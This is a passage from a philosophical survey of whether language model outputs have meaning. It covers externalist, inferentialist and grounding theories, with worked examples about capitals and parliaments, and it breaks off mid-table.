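The claim about vectors is true only of the network's first step. Later layers revise each vector based on its neighbors, and researchers cited by Mandelkern and Linzen found that the revised vectors for an ambiguous word cluster by sense. The point about proteins concerns a type of network before training, so it is little help in determining what a network contains after learning from English. Drawing conclusions about the model's beliefs from its training objective is the redescription fallacy. Random selection is a better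 reason for doubt when a model gives substantial probability to two incompatible answers, but a much weaker one when "Madrid" has nearly all the probability. Since Hattiangadi and Schoubye define implicit intentions by the role of internal states in producing words, experiments on those states should be relevant to premise 2.

#### Ersatz meaning and English*

Hattiangadi and Schoubye argue that we can learn from a language model's outputs even if they are meaningless, because readers give them *ersatz meaning*. We pretend that a competent English speaker wrote the text and interpret it as we would that speaker's words. When a chatbot answers a question about flying mammals with "Yes, a bat is a mammal", we take "bat" to mean the animal because only that reading makes the answer relevant and informative. On their view, this is no different in principle from reading a sentence into an ant's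 trail, though it is far more useful.

Lederman and Mahowald's comparison of language models to photocopiers suggests that a model's outputs have more than ersatz meaning. Hattiangadi and Schoubye agree that a photocopy is meaningful, because it preserves the meaning the original's author gave it, but they deny that models preserve meaning. They imagine a language, English*, with the same syntax as English but wildly different meanings. If the people who wrote the corpus had spoken English* and produced a corpus with exactly the same statistical patterns, the model would have learned the same weights and produced the same outputs. They conclude that its outputs are sensitive to statistical patterns and not to whether anyone can understand the text.

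The English* case does show that the weights alone do not determine what the outputs mean, but externalists already believe this. People on Earth and Twin Earth could be alike inside and still refer to different liquids. In the same way, the model's outputs could mean one thing after training on English and another after training on English*. The test would also imply that a photocopy of *Silent Spring* lacks Carson's meaning, since a photocopier responds only to marks on paper and would make an identical copy if she had written the book in English*. Yet Hattiangadi and Schoubye accept that the copy has her meaning.

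They can still point out that a copier reproduces one author's text, whereas a model assembles a new sentence that no author intended. This is the real difficulty for the library view, but it brings the argument back to premise 1 and the question of whether following the conventions of English is enough to give a new sentence its English meaning.

### Where the rivals disagree

| View | Premise it rejects | What gives the output meaning |
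|---|---|---|
| Mandelkern and Linzen | 1, if it requires a specific intention for each word; they leave open whether models have a more general one | The history of words in a speech community |
| Koch | 1, while accepting 2 | A design that continues the use of words in the corpus |
| Pepp | 1 | Repetition of words that already refer |
| Borg | 1 | Deference to the community |
| Grindrod | 1 | Public practices that the model draws on |
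| Green | 1 | Use of words in a way that is sensitive to grammar |
| Lederman and Mahowald | 1 for ordinary text, 2 for new names | Human texts, or the model's own intentions when it introduces a name |

Most of these views could still be true if models had no intentions. Finding that a model has intentions would refute Hattiangadi and Schoubye's argument, but it would not show that any of the rival views about reference is right.

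### Sentence meaning, speaker meaning and understanding

The externalist case is strongest for *sentence meaning*. "Madrid is the capital of Spain" follows the conventions of English, and its words reached the model from people who used them to talk about Madrid and Spain. It is reasonable to conclude that the sentence has its English meaning when Claude outputs it, and that this meaning is derived from human use. The alternative is that the output is true only within a pretense, and that a chatbot's false statement about Peano is likewise false only within one. The case is weaker for "he", "that" and "tall" where the surrounding text does not determine what they stand for. Kripke's causal chains also do not explain what "not" and "if" mean.

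None of this gives the model *speaker meaning*. Mandelkern and Linzen, like Koch, set aside whether the model itself refers, though Koch has some sympathy for the idea that it refers to whatever its words refer to. In her talk *Is LLM Meaning an Illusion?*, Pepp distinguishes meaning that comes from a producer's beliefs and intentions from meaning that comes from the language used. She argues that human speech has both, while a model's output has only the second. Showing that Claude means something by its sentence would require evidence of a communicative intention, which a causal chain back to Madrid does not provide.

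Externalism implies even less about *understanding*, because it makes reference so easy. Luke refers to Peano without knowing anything true about his work, and Green can utter a true Swahili sentence about a dog without knowing what it means. A model could refer to everything in the encyclopedia in this way and understand none of it. People can also understand a great deal when reference fails. In 1859 the astronomer Urbain Le Verrier proposed an unseen planet inside Mercury's orbit, which came to be called Vulcan. No such planet exists, so the name referred to nothing, but astronomers who used it knew what would follow if Vulcan existed and what observations would count against its existence.

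## Meaning as a role in inference

Astronomers understood the name "Vulcan", which referred to nothing, by understanding its place in their reasoning. Some philosophers think that a word's place in reasoning, or inferential role, is central to the meaning of all words, including those that do refer. In *Factuality Beyond Reference in LLMs*, Poibeau gives a reason to look beyond reference for language models in particular: a model may refer successfully and still produce false or unstable statements.

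Few everyday inferences depend on formal logic. "It is raining, so the streets will be wet" is a good inference because of what the words mean, not its form. *Elenchus* (2026), a paper on building databases from dialogues with experts, recounts that Wilfrid Sellars revived the medieval term *material* for such inferences in 1953. Material inferences usually allow exceptions. If we know that Madrid is the capital of Spain, we can reasonably infer that Spain's parliament meets there, and it does. But the same inference fails for the Netherlands, whose capital is Amsterdam but whose parliament meets in The Hague.

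### Roles in a mind and roles in a community

According to *conceptual role semantics*, the content of a mental state depends on what causes it, what it causes, and its role in inference. For example, seeing drops on a window tends to cause the belief that it is raining, and that belief, together with a wish to stay dry, tends to make a person take an umbrella. On this view, a state inside a language model could have the same content only if it played a similar role in the model. Ned Block, who imagined the lookup-table machine, defended a version of the theory in 1986.

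Robert Brandom, a philosopher at the University of Pittsburgh, starts instead from what speakers do in public. His view, *inferentialism*, is that someone who asserts a sentence takes on a commitment that others can challenge. Brandom (2018) holds that speakers have to know what an assertion commits them to, what would entitle them to make it, and what is incompatible with it. Kublikowski (2025), in *What Is Distinctive About Human Intelligence in the Context of Artificial Intelligence?*, recounts Brandom's example of a parrot that says "red" when it sees something red. The parrot applies the word correctly but does not understand it, because it does not know that whatever is red is colored.

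Conceptual role semantics is about the inferences a mind tends to draw, including bad ones, whereas Brandom is concerned with the inferences speakers ought to accept. A proponent of the first theory would therefore look inside a language model, while a follower of Brandom would ask about the model's standing among speakers.

### Meaning without reference

In 2022, Steven Piantadosi and Felix Hill applied the idea of conceptual roles to language models. According to Gubelmann's *Pragmatic Norms Are All You Need* (2024), they argued, against Bender and Koller, that a system can have meaning without reference. They took language models' performance as evidence that the models had learned conceptual roles, and so probably meanings.

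Performance has improved enormously since then, but good performance is still not enough to show that a model's internal states play the right roles in inference. Block's hypothetical machine converses well using a lookup table, and none of its internal states play those roles. A language model is not a lookup table, so its performance is better evidence than the machine's would be, but experiments on its internal states would test more directly whether they play those roles.

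Anders Søgaard argued in 2022 that machines are capable of "inferential semantics". Landgrebe and Smith replied that he had confused language as people use it with the inert strings of symbols on a hard drive. A stored corpus is inert, but a running model processes the strings, and the dispute is over whether that processing amounts to inference.

Jerry Fodor and Ernest Lepore raised a more general problem, called *holism*. Suppose Ana infers "The parliament meets there" from "That city is the capital", and Ben does not. If every inference contributes to meaning, they mean different things by "capital" and are not really disagreeing about the Netherlands. Likewise, any further training that changed some of a model's inferences would change the meanings of its words. Perhaps only certain inferences fix meaning, but philosophers have never agreed on which ones. At the Zurich conference *Exploring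 Reasons, Rationality, and Rationalism* (2025), Shuhei Shimamura proposed that the linguistic community settles which inferences are correct. Ana and Ben would then mean the same thing by "capital", and perhaps the model would too. But what the model meant would no longer depend only on what happens inside it.

Inferential roles may also fail to determine what makes a sentence true. The people of Earth and Twin Earth could draw the same inferences with "water" and still be talking about different liquids. Block responded by treating conceptual role and reference as separate components of meaning. This division suits language models fairly well, because a word's history could supply its reference even if the model's internal states did not. But Piantadosi and Hill's argument, if it succeeds, then shows only that language models have the conceptual-role component.

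#### Whether the role must include perception

Block's conceptual roles run from sensory input to behavior, so a model that only receives and produces text seems to lack part of them. David Chalmers argues in *Does Thought Require Sensory Grounding?* (2024) that lacking senses does not in itself prevent thinking or understanding. He considers "pure thinkers", beings that think but perceive nothing. They might not fully master the concept of redness, but they could have it partially by relying on other people's use of the word, or by grasping how red relates to other things. On this view, a text-only model could understand "prime number" better than "red".

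Ryan Simonelli of Wuhan University goes further and excludes perception from the theory of meaning. Simonelli (2025), in *How to be a hyper-inferentialist*, objects that a rule leading from a perceptual state to "The ball is red" is circular. To say which state the rule applies to, we have to describe it as seeing that the ball is red, which already uses the meaning we wanted to explain. Simonelli instead relies on rules that connect sentences only to other sentences. For example, from "The ball is in front of Ana", "The ball is red" and "The lighting is good", we can infer "Ana sees that the ball is red."

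A language model can learn this rule from text. But someone who knew only such rules could not tell by looking whether a ball was red, which is the one thing the parrot can do. Simonelli has to treat that skill as separate from knowing what "red" means. This separation is hard to accept for color words and much easier to accept for words like "parliament". The problem is also smaller for current models that accept images.

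### Keeping score in a conversation

Brandom uses the term *scorekeeping* for the way speakers keep track of one another's commitments and entitlements. Speakers who make a claim are committed to it and to whatever follows from it, and they have to defend or withdraw the claim if someone challenges it. An entitlement is the right to make the claim, typically because the speaker has a good reason. People can have a commitment without the entitlement, as when they assert a baseless rumor. Two claims are incompatible if commitment to one rules out entitlement to the other.

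Suppose Ana and Ben want to watch a debate in the Dutch parliament. Ana tells Ben that the parliament meets in Amsterdam. He asks how she knows, and she replies that Amsterdam is the capital. Ben then says that he visited the parliament last year and it was in The Hague. Ana takes back her claim. Ben's score for her changes as follows:

| Event | Ana's commitments | Her entitlement, according to Ben |
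|---|---|---|
| She makes the claim | The parliament meets in Amsterdam | Yes, until something counts against it |
| She gives a reason | Also that Amsterdam is the capital | Yes to both |
| He mentions The Hague | The same two | Only to Amsterdam's being the capital |
| She withdraws the claim | Only that Amsterdam is the capital | Yes |

The full score would be much longer. In a similar example from *Stress-Testing the Reasoning Competence of LLMs With Proofs Under Minimal Formalism* (2026), anyone who claims that Paris is the capital of France is also committed to the claim that France is a sovereign country. Ana keeps a score for Ben too, and he now has to defend his story about the visit if challenged. Other people can also rely on an assertion. If Ben had believed Ana and told his friend Clara that the parliament meets in Amsterdam, and Clara had challenged him, he could have referred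 her to Ana.

### The same conversation with a model

Suppose a language model produces Ana's side of the conversation word for word. Ben could fill in the same table, recording a commitment in the first row when the claim appears on his screen, but it is not clear whose commitment it is. The model's weights also produce answers for millions of other people, and the company that trained the model has probably never considered the claim.

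When Ben asks for a reason, the model outputs that Amsterdam is the capital. The reason is relevant, but it may have played no part in producing the original claim. That matters for conceptual role semantics, which is about what causes what in a mind. It matters less for Brandom, because people also defend their claims with reasons they think of afterward, and such a reason can still entitle them to the claim.

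Ben's remark about The Hague will probably lead the model to output a correction. But to keep score properly, the model would have to distinguish good objections from bad ones rather than give way to all of them. Muhammad (2026), in *From Reasons to Reason-Shaped Prose*, tested a related ability by treating an answer from Claude as a set of commitments. He first pushed the discussion toward morally loaded terms, then stipulated an empirical finding that conflicted with one of Claude's optimistic premises. Claude remained coherent and could discuss revising its position, but Muhammad judged that it did not "cleanly own withdrawals". This was a close reading of one conversation, so it illustrates the difficulty but doesn't show how common it is.

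The correction then remains in the text of the conversation. In a new conversation the same weights may produce the Amsterdam claim again, unless the harness has stored a note. If Ana repeated the claim, Ben would remind her that she had taken it back. Finally, if Clara challenges Ben, he can tell her that he got the claim from a chatbot. This is a reason to believe it if the chatbot is usually right about such things. The reading on a good thermometer is likewise a reason to believe that it is cold, although nobody holds the thermometer answerable for it.

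*Asymmetric Communication* (2026) argues that scorekeeping requires people to assess one another and hold one another accountable. A model can do some of the assessing. If Ben contradicts himself, it may point this out and ask which claim he wants to keep. Accountability is harder, because nothing in the conversation determines who or what has to bear the consequences of the score.

### Two defenses based on norms

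Arai and Tsugawa (2024), in *Do Large Language Models Advocate for Inferentialism?*, argue that Brandom's theory fits language models better than its rivals do. They consider the distributional theory, that a word's meaning is the pattern of contexts in which it appears, too limited to explain newer models, which revise each word's vector according to its context. They cite experiments in which vector arithmetic relating words like "king" and "queen" was less accurate in these models than in older ones. They also reject the theory that a sentence's meaning is the conditions under which it is true, partly because it implies that the output of language models is meaningless, which they find counterintuitive. Hattiangadi and Schoubye accept that implication, so appealing to intuition does not settle the disagreement.

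Arai and Tsugawa's positive case uses three parts of Brandom's theory: inference, substitution and anaphora. Brandom uses substitution to extend the theory from sentences to words, by asking which replacements keep good inferences good. Anaphora is the relation between a pronoun and the earlier expression it refers back to. None of these requires a speaker to compare words with things, and Arai and Tsugawa argue that a model processes language in this way too. They acknowledge a tension, since Brandom describes inferences among sentences while a network computes with vectors. They also point out that Brandom explains public language before he explains mental states, so they can leave open whether models have intentions. That is an advantage over theories like Grice's, but Brandom's theory still requires commitments, and the model version of Ana's conversation made it doubtful that a model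 has any.

Arai and Tsugawa look for norms in the training on people's rankings of answers. They suggest a *consensus* theory of truth for models, on which truth depends on agreement. But if all the rankers thought that the Dutch parliament met in Amsterdam, they would all be wrong. Brandom has a better account for this purpose, in which "That's true" works somewhat like a pronoun, picking up an earlier sentence and endorsing it. A reader who says "That's true" about a model's output therefore takes on a commitment, whether or not the model has one.

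Gubelmann uses norms to argue that Harnad's grounding problem, the question of how symbols connect with things, does not apply to language models. He first extends Bender and Koller's octopus story. Suppose the octopus also listens to two islanders who are experts at fighting off bears with sticks and talk about nothing else. It could then advise A competently, although it would have no more contact with sticks than before. If someone still thinks the octopus needs grounding, the worry is philosophical and not about what the octopus can do.

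Gubelmann traces the grounding problem to Fodor's theory that people think in an internal language of symbols. Since nobody consciously uses these symbols, something has to connect them with the world. English words are different, he argues, because they get their meaning from conventional norms for using them correctly. The grounding problem would apply to a language model only if we assumed that the model had an internal language like Fodor's, or that meaning in general is a mapping from words to things.

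This is a good reply to anyone who assumes that meaning must be such a mapping. However, the norms for using "stick" involve sticks themselves. Someone who reasoned perfectly about sticks but called every umbrella a stick would misuse the word. The grounding problem therefore returns as the question of whether a text-only model can comply with this part of the norms.

### Following a norm or only conforming to it

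Critics of language models say that they conform to the norms of language without following them. A planet conforms to Kepler's laws of motion in this way and cannot make a mistake, whereas a chess player can make an illegal move, to which the opponent will object. *Commentary on “LLMs and the Logical Space of Reasons”* (Sambrotta, 2026) summarizes and extends an article that bases this argument on Ludwig Wittgenstein and Brandom.

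Brandom rejects *regularism*, the view that following a rule is just behaving regularly, because any finite series of actions fits many rules. If a child has added correctly up to 100, the child's behavior fits addition, but it also fits the rule "add up to 100, and after that always answer 5". That behavior alone does not make 5 a wrong answer to the next sum. Brandom also denies that following a rule always involves consulting a stated rule, because the person would need another rule for interpreting that one, and so on. He thinks norms exist in practices where people treat what others do as correct or incorrect.

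According to the article that Sambrotta discusses, models learn only which words tend to follow others. Their training does include correction, but Sambrotta argues that it differs from the correction a child gets, because people who correct a child treat the child as answerable for a claim. The usual formula for learning from rankings, which Arai and Tsugawa give, makes the contrast clearer. Engineers train a *reward model*, a network that scores answers, by minimizing

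L(θ) = −E[ln σ(r(x, y₁) − r(x, y₂))]

Here x is the prompt, y₁ is the answer that a person preferred, y₂ is the other answer and r is the score. E is the average over all comparisons, θ is the reward model's weights, and σ converts the difference in scores into a number between 0 and 1. If the preferred answer scores 2 points higher, the loss for that comparison is about 0.13. If it scores 2 points lower, the loss is about 2.13. The language model then learns to produce answers with high scores. The formula doesn't include the person's reason, so the loss is the same whether they preferred "The Hague" because it was correct or because it was shorter.

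But parents also often correct children without giving a reason. Regularism is also false of people, so a critic cannot show that models fail to follow norms merely by describing their mechanism as statistical. A description of the neurons in Ana's brain would not mention norms either. If Brandom is right, Ana follows norms because of her place in a practice, and the critics have to show that a model could not have a place in one.

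Several speakers at the Zurich conference argued that a model could not take part in linguistic practice. Bahareh Izadi argued that models meet none of three requirements for taking part: recognizing others as authorities who can hold one to account, being able to undertake commitments, and having a standing in the linguistic community. The last requirement depends partly on how the community treats the model. Communities already give companies a standing that lets them make and break promises, though companies act through people who understand what they are promising. Ulf Hlobil argued that an AI system could genuinely follow norms only if its nature set a standard of well-being for it, which is similar to the enactivists' requirement that something be at stake. Gubelmann, who also spoke there, argued that following norms requires the ability to set goals for oneself and sometimes violate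 them. He said software might lack this ability, so models may not be able to speak even if they have no grounding problem.

Simonelli defended the opposite view there, in a talk that became an article in 2026. He used Brandom's distinction between *sentience*, the awareness that animals have of their surroundings, and *sapience*, the capacity for conceptual understanding. Simonelli argued that training on language alone is enough to master inferences, and that language models therefore have concepts and are sapient without being sentient. Philosophers have commonly thought that sapience requires sentience. Sambrotta answers that we cannot infer either capacity from output alone, and that models lack the normative status that sapience requires.

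Simonelli's case is strongest if sapience only requires knowing which claims support or rule out others, since current models do this well on many subjects. It is weaker if sapience also requires being bound by what follows from one's claims. Kublikowski adds a third requirement, awareness of one's own rational activity, which would make the dispute about consciousness.

### Who is responsible for the output

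Responsibility matters in practice because readers build on what models write. *Saying More Than They Know* (2026) examines text that claims more than its evidence supports. If a model describes a tentative result as settled, readers may use it as a premise. A human author would have to answer for the exaggeration, but when a model produces it, the error can spread without anyone being held responsible.

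One proposal is that a model makes *proxy assertions* on behalf of someone else. This works well when an airline's website chatbot promises a refund, because the airline is an obvious candidate for responsibility. Sambrotta objects that in ordinary use the model doesn't speak on behalf of any identifiable person or organization. The company that trained the model could accept responsibility for defects in its product, but that would be different from asserting every sentence the product outputs.

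Another proposal compares models to small children, who make *proto-assertions* before they can take full responsibility for what they say. Sambrotta rejects this too, arguing that a child has partly grasped the norms of inference while a model responds only to statistics. But Simonelli and his critics disagree about whether statistical training can produce a partial grasp of those norms, so Sambrotta cannot simply assume that it doesn't. The comparison is also weak because adults expect the child to take over responsibility later and teach accordingly.

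Sambrotta prefers to treat the output as simulated assertion. Users play along as if a responsible speaker had produced it, and he calls the result a "degenerate speech act". This explains why people argue with chatbots and ask them to take things back. The view resembles Hattiangadi and Schoubye's ersatz meaning, but the two differ about sentence meaning. An output might be a meaningful English sentence without being an assertion, as an actor's line is.

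### Computer-checked proofs as a test

Mathematics is the most favorable case for these theories, because inference carries most of the meaning there. *On the Concept of Arithmetic Conseqeunce* (2026) describes an approach that starts from a speaker's inferential commitments instead of a domain of objects that exist independently. The rules for "and", written ∧, are an example:

- From A and B, infer A ∧ B.
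- From A ∧ B, infer A.
- From A ∧ B, infer B.

On this approach, someone who can use these rules knows what "and" means. Similarly, a Lean user can prove A ∧ B by supplying a proof of A and a proof of B. The proof of the Riemann hypothesis that Alpöge found with Claude is 17 million lines of Lean. The Lean and Mathlib communities certified it as correct in November 2026 in *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis*.

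For conceptual role semantics, the proof is strong evidence that some of Claude's internal states are related to one another much as the mathematical claims are, because nobody could write so long a proof by luck. But the evidence is less direct than it looks, since Alpöge guided the work and a proof checker can reject bad steps until a good one turns up. Still, there are far too many possible steps to try them all, so something had to select the promising ones.

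A proof checker shows that correct inference is not enough for understanding. It reliably tests every step of a proof, yet few people would say that it understands the Riemann hypothesis. A defender of conceptual roles can answer that "prime number" has a much richer role in Claude than in the proof checker, since Claude can explain the hypothesis in English, suggest a strategy for proving it and say why it matters. Block's requirement of perception matters less here, because nobody perceives the zeros of a function. It still matters a little, because people also use number words to count things they can see, such as apples.

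Brandom's theory separates entitlement to a claim from commitment to it. Anyone who asserts the Riemann hypothesis can now refer a challenger to the proof, whatever Claude is. Certification of the proof does not show that Claude has committed itself to the theorem. In a new conversation, without notes or a search tool, the same model would probably describe the hypothesis as unproved, because its training text described it that way. A mathematician who did the same would owe colleagues an explanation. For Simonelli, mastery of the inferences would be enough for mathematical understanding, while for Sambrotta a model that produced even a perfect proof would still not be taking part in the practice of asserting.

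Success in proof is also weaker evidence about ordinary words. *Taking nonlogical concepts seriously* explains that logically valid inference is reliable because it presupposes nothing about its subject matter. But the inference from "capital" to "seat of parliament" depends on its subject matter. A proof checker could accept it only if someone supplied a premise that excluded the Netherlands, and nobody could find that premise by logic alone.

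## Grounding in perception, action and selection

To find out that the Dutch parliament meets in The Hague, a person has to go and look or learn it from someone who did, because logic alone cannot show it. Theories of grounding hold that this kind of contact with the world gives words and thoughts their content. They disagree about whether a system has to make the contact itself, and about what else it needs.

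### Harnad's problem and embodied meaning

Stevan Harnad named the *symbol grounding problem* in 1990. He had in mind AI programs that handled symbols by rules based only on the symbols' shapes. A user could read a symbol as being about horses, but nothing connected the program with horses. Harnad asked how symbols could have original meaning, that is, meaning that belongs to the system itself. In his example, a person trying to learn Chinese from only a Chinese–Chinese dictionary faces the same problem.

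Harnad proposed building symbols up from perception, using two kinds of representation. *Iconic* representations preserve the shapes that things project onto a system's senses, and let it judge whether two things look alike. *Categorical* representations keep only the features that members of a category share, and let the system identify new members. The name "horse" is grounded for a system that can identify horses this way. If the system can also identify stripes, it can learn "zebra" from the description "striped horse" and recognize the first zebra it sees, so only some words need a direct connection to perception. Harnad expected neural networks to learn the categories and a symbolic program to combine their names.

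According to *embodied theories of meaning*, perception and action are part of understanding a word. In the psychologist Lawrence Barsalou's 1999 theory, concepts are built from traces of perceptual experience. The concept of football might include traces of kicking, seeing a pitch and hearing the ball. Understanding "grasp" might involve knowing how it feels to close one's fingers around something and adjust the grip. Such theories are convincing for words like "football" and "grasp" but have more trouble explaining abstract words like "parliament".

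### Which kind of grounding matters

Coelho Mollo and Millière (2023), in *The Vector Grounding Problem*, ask Harnad's question about language models, which compute with vectors instead of symbols. They point out that researchers use "grounding" for at least five different relations:

| Kind of grounding | What it connects | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Referential | A representation and something in the world | "Dog" and dogs |
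| Sensorimotor | A word and representations from perception or movement | "Dog" and a remembered image of a dog |
| Relational | A word and other words | "Dog", "pet" and "furry" |
| Communicative | One speaker's use of a word and another's | Two people check that they mean the same thing by "dog" |
| Epistemic | A word and stored information | "Dog" and a database entry about dogs |

Coelho Mollo and Millière argue that only referential grounding bears directly on original meaning. The other four kinds connect representations with further representations, or assume that speakers' words already have content. Even Harnad's solution is incomplete, since we still have to explain what makes the image of a dog an image of dogs. They make an exception for words like "and", whose meaning may consist entirely of their role in inference. In *How Do We Ground ‘Grounding’*, Cojocariu (2026) agrees that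 referential grounding is the relevant kind but thinks the problem remains unsolved.

Harnad could object that his categories respond to dogs themselves, through the senses. According to Rhee (2026), in *Beyond Hooking Onto the World*, Coelho Mollo and Millière now also count direct sensory contact as a form of sensorimotor grounding, but deny that reference requires it. Most people have never had contact with enriched uranium but can still think and talk about it.

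### How a state can be wrong

According to *teleosemantics*, what a state refers to depends on its history of selection as well as on causation. Causation alone is not enough, because smoke carries information about the fire that causes it but cannot misrepresent that fire. Selection adds the possibility of failure. Hearts have the function of pumping blood because earlier hearts helped animals survive by pumping it, and a heart that stops fails to perform this function. Similarly, on this view, a state represents what it was selected to carry information about, and it misrepresents when it fails to carry that information.

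The standard example is a frog. When a small dark thing moves across its field of view, certain cells fire and the frog snaps. Usually it catches a fly, but sometimes it snaps at a bee and gets stung. If the cells represented whatever makes them fire, they would represent bees as well as flies, and the frog would never be wrong. But these cells exist because their firing helped the frog's ancestors catch food. A teleosemanticist can therefore say that the firing means something like "food there", which is false when the thing is a bee.

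Fred Dretske started from information and held that a state gains content when it comes to control behavior because of what it indicates. Ruth Millikan started from the systems that use the state and held that its content is what had to be true for them to do their job. A frog's digestion needs food, so on her account the frog's perceptual state represents food. Nicholas Shea includes learning within a single lifetime among the histories that can give a state content. He also holds that a state can represent something by sharing its structure, as a map does.

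The flies that the frog's ancestors ate were both food and small dark moving things, so it is hard to say which of these the firing means. If it means only "small dark moving thing", the frog is right about the bee and just unlucky. Coelho Mollo and Millière think philosophers have worried too much about such cases, because a theory of content should be judged by how well it explains a system. But the difficulty matters for chatbots, because training can favor both true answers and answers that people believe.

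### From text to the world

The final version of the argument, *The Vector Grounding Problem* (2026), sets two conditions for referential grounding. A system's internal states must have suitable causal and informational relations to the world, and a history of selection must have given them the function of carrying that information.

Language models meet the causal condition through text, which reflects the world its writers live in. For example, writers tend to mention events in the order they happened, as in "Veni, vidi, vici". This connection to the world is indirect, as is most people's connection to uranium. Coelho Mollo and Millière regard the model as one more link in a chain of testimony.

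The selection condition is harder to meet, because pretraining rewards a network only for predicting tokens. Coelho Mollo and Millière therefore rely mainly on post-training. They describe a simplified case in which judges care only about accuracy:

1. Judges choose the more accurate answer from each pair, and training makes the chosen answers more probable.
2. Some internal states help to produce the chosen answers because they carry information about the facts, such as which city is Spain's capital. Training preserves and strengthens these states.
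3. The states thereby acquire the function of tracking those facts, much as the frog's cells acquired the function of tracking food.
4. When these states help to produce a sentence, the sentence has a meaning that does not depend on a reader's interpretation.

If the model then answers "Barcelona", one of its states has failed at its function. A model can therefore fabricate answers and still be grounded, just as a frog that snaps at bees can still represent food.

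But the frog's difficulty arises again at step 3. Judges choose the answers they believe, and they can share a mistake, so a state might have the function of tracking what judges accept rather than what is true. Automatic checks avoid some of this problem, but engineers have no such checks for most facts about Spain.

Grindrod, who argued that models draw on public practices of naming, has a different objection. He finds it odd that a relatively marginal stage of training should determine whether a model has content, when pretraining already produces impressive models. Coelho Mollo and Millière reply that they are not trying to explain why models are impressive, since simple animals have states with content and a complex system could perform well without any. *Meaning and understanding in large language models* (2023) asks whether models could be just as successful without referential grounding,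 and the same reply allows that perhaps they could. But this makes it harder to justify attributing content to models, because a common reason for attributing representations to a system is that they help explain what it does.

Coelho Mollo and Millière argue more tentatively that pretraining alone can sometimes be enough. People can describe the same situation in a vast number of sentences, so a network can often predict text more efficiently by tracking the situation than by memorizing the sentences. Their main example is a network trained only on records of Othello games, which developed internal states that track the board. They expect this only in limited domains, since ordinary text rarely follows such strict rules.

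Suppose someone fills a new network with random weights that happen to match those of a trained chatbot exactly. The new network would give the same answers, but Coelho Mollo and Millière hold that its states would represent nothing until further training gave them a history. No experiment on the two networks could detect the difference. Anyone who thinks that meaning depends on what a system can do will find their view hard to accept.

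Coelho Mollo and Millière looked back on the paper in a 2026 post for the Brains Blog. Wojciech Kryszak commented that engineers also adjust a PID controller, a simple device that can keep an oven at a steady temperature, so that its internal states guide successful behavior, and he asked what the difference was. Coelho Mollo and Millière could accept that the controller has a state with very simple content, because they do not claim that content brings understanding. They note that cells in the visual cortex represent edges but do not understand or know anything about them.

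### Whether models only borrow their grounding

In *A Categorical Analysis of Large Language Models*, Floridi, Jia and Tohmé (2025) argue that models bypass the grounding problem without solving it. On their account, people have already connected words with things by perceiving, acting and holding one another responsible for what they say. A model uses the text these people wrote, and its apparent grasp of meaning belongs to them.

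They set out the relation between people and models in category theory, a branch of mathematics that describes how processes combine. A person in a situation h can consult reliable texts and interpret them, which gives a set of propositions T(h). The person can also ask a model and interpret its output, which gives a set M(h). The model is reliable in that situation if

M(h) ⊆ T(h)

This means the texts support everything in the output. In the diagram, a separate arrow from people to the world stands for experience, and the model's route has no such arrow.

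The formula does not measure truth or grounding. In an example from Floridi and colleagues, a customer-service chatbot correctly answers a programming question, but the answer counts as a failure because the company's documents cover only its services. The conclusion that models lack grounding needs a separate philosophical argument, because the missing arrow in the diagram only reflects the initial assumption that they have no experience of the world.

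According to that argument, a model learns that people say "Paris is the capital of France", but does not learn that Paris is the capital of France. If a state inside the model tracks Paris, it does so only because people connected the word with the city. Coelho Mollo and Millière accept this dependence, but think that how the state got its meaning is a separate question from whether the meaning depends on an interpreter. Someone who learns about uranium entirely from books depends on physicists in the same way, yet that person's thoughts are about uranium whether or not anyone interprets them.

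Floridi and colleagues can answer that the reader has seen and handled other things, and that what the reader learns from books builds on this experience, as "zebra" builds on "horse". They cite the philosopher Guy Dove, who argued in 2024 that human knowledge of meaning rests only partly on the senses and movement. Language gives people access to abstract and distant matters, but Dove thinks this ability depends on an embodied foundation that models lack. This difference between the reader and the model is real, but it does not show that the model's states are about nothing. The circumvention argument also deals less fully with selection than with causal contact. During post-training, people judge whether the model's own answers are true, a test that training on the original corpus did not include.

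### Referential profiles

Rhee thinks both sides treat reference too much like a link between one word and one thing. In a geography lesson, "Paris" brings to mind the capital of France. In other contexts it may suggest the Louvre, the attacks of 2015 or a childhood trip, and in "Paris, Texas" it names a different place. Rhee proposes that people refer to something using a *referential profile*, an organized set of ways to identify it, distinguish it from other things, draw inferences about it and correct mistakes. Two people can have different memories of Paris and still talk about the same city, because their profiles overlap enough for them to correct each other.

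Models, according to Rhee, inherit parts of these profiles through the causal chain that runs from the world through people's writing to a model's weights. Part of the process is visible in the training formula. For each token v in the vocabulary, the network computes a score, and the gradient of the training loss L with respect to that score is

∂L/∂(score of v) = p(v) − 1 if v is the token that came next, and p(v) otherwise

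Here p(v) is the probability the network gave to v. Suppose a partly trained network reads "Paris is the capital of" and gives "France" a probability of 0.6 and "Texas" 0.1. If the next word is "France", the gradients are −0.4 for "France" and 0.1 for "Texas". Training moves scores in the opposite direction, so the score for "France" goes up and the score for "Texas" goes down. If "Texas" follows "She drove from Dallas to Paris," training raises the score for "Texas" instead. Over many examples, the network learns which continuations fit which contexts.

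This helps explain how a model can distinguish two places with the same name. But the calculation, like the cosines of word counts, does not connect the word "Paris" with the city. That connection has to come from the causal chain, so profiles add detail to the causal condition without replacing it. Rhee describes the resulting reference as derivative and does not claim that models understand or refer as people do. Rhee attributes many of a model's false answers to activation of the wrong profile, whereas Floridi and colleagues attribute them to a complete lack of grounding.

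### Grounding by degrees

In *Understanding AI*, Lyre (2024) argues that grounding comes in degrees, even among people, since a newborn or a person with severe dementia has little or none. He distinguishes functional grounding, which concerns the roles of internal states, from social grounding in a community of speakers and causal grounding in the world. He judges that language models have decent functional grounding, weak social grounding and indirect causal grounding. He considers their development of world models the strongest evidence, and concludes that they already understand language in an elementary sense.

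Lyre also challenges critics to explain how a model could be a "semantic zombie", a system that behaves as if its states had content when they have none. Philosophers usually posit mental content to explain behavior, so critics who deny the content need another explanation. Floridi and colleagues attribute the behavior to patterns that people left in the text. Whether this explanation is adequate depends partly on whether a model could use those patterns so well without internal states that track what the text is about. Even if it could not, Lyre would still need a reason to call such tracking understanding, and Coelho Mollo and Millière decline to call it that.

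### Five systems compared

These positions differ most clearly when we apply them to particular systems. Rhee and Lyre focus on language models, so we extended their criteria to other cases to fill in the last three entries in their columns.

| System | Harnad's 1990 proposal | Coelho Mollo and Millière | Floridi and colleagues | Rhee | Lyre |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Text-only pretrained model | No grounding | Possible in limited domains | Borrowed only | Derivative reference | Indirect causal grounding |
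| Post-trained chatbot | No grounding | Yes, where training rewarded truth | Borrowed, perhaps more reliable | Derivative, with adjusted profiles | Perhaps more social grounding |
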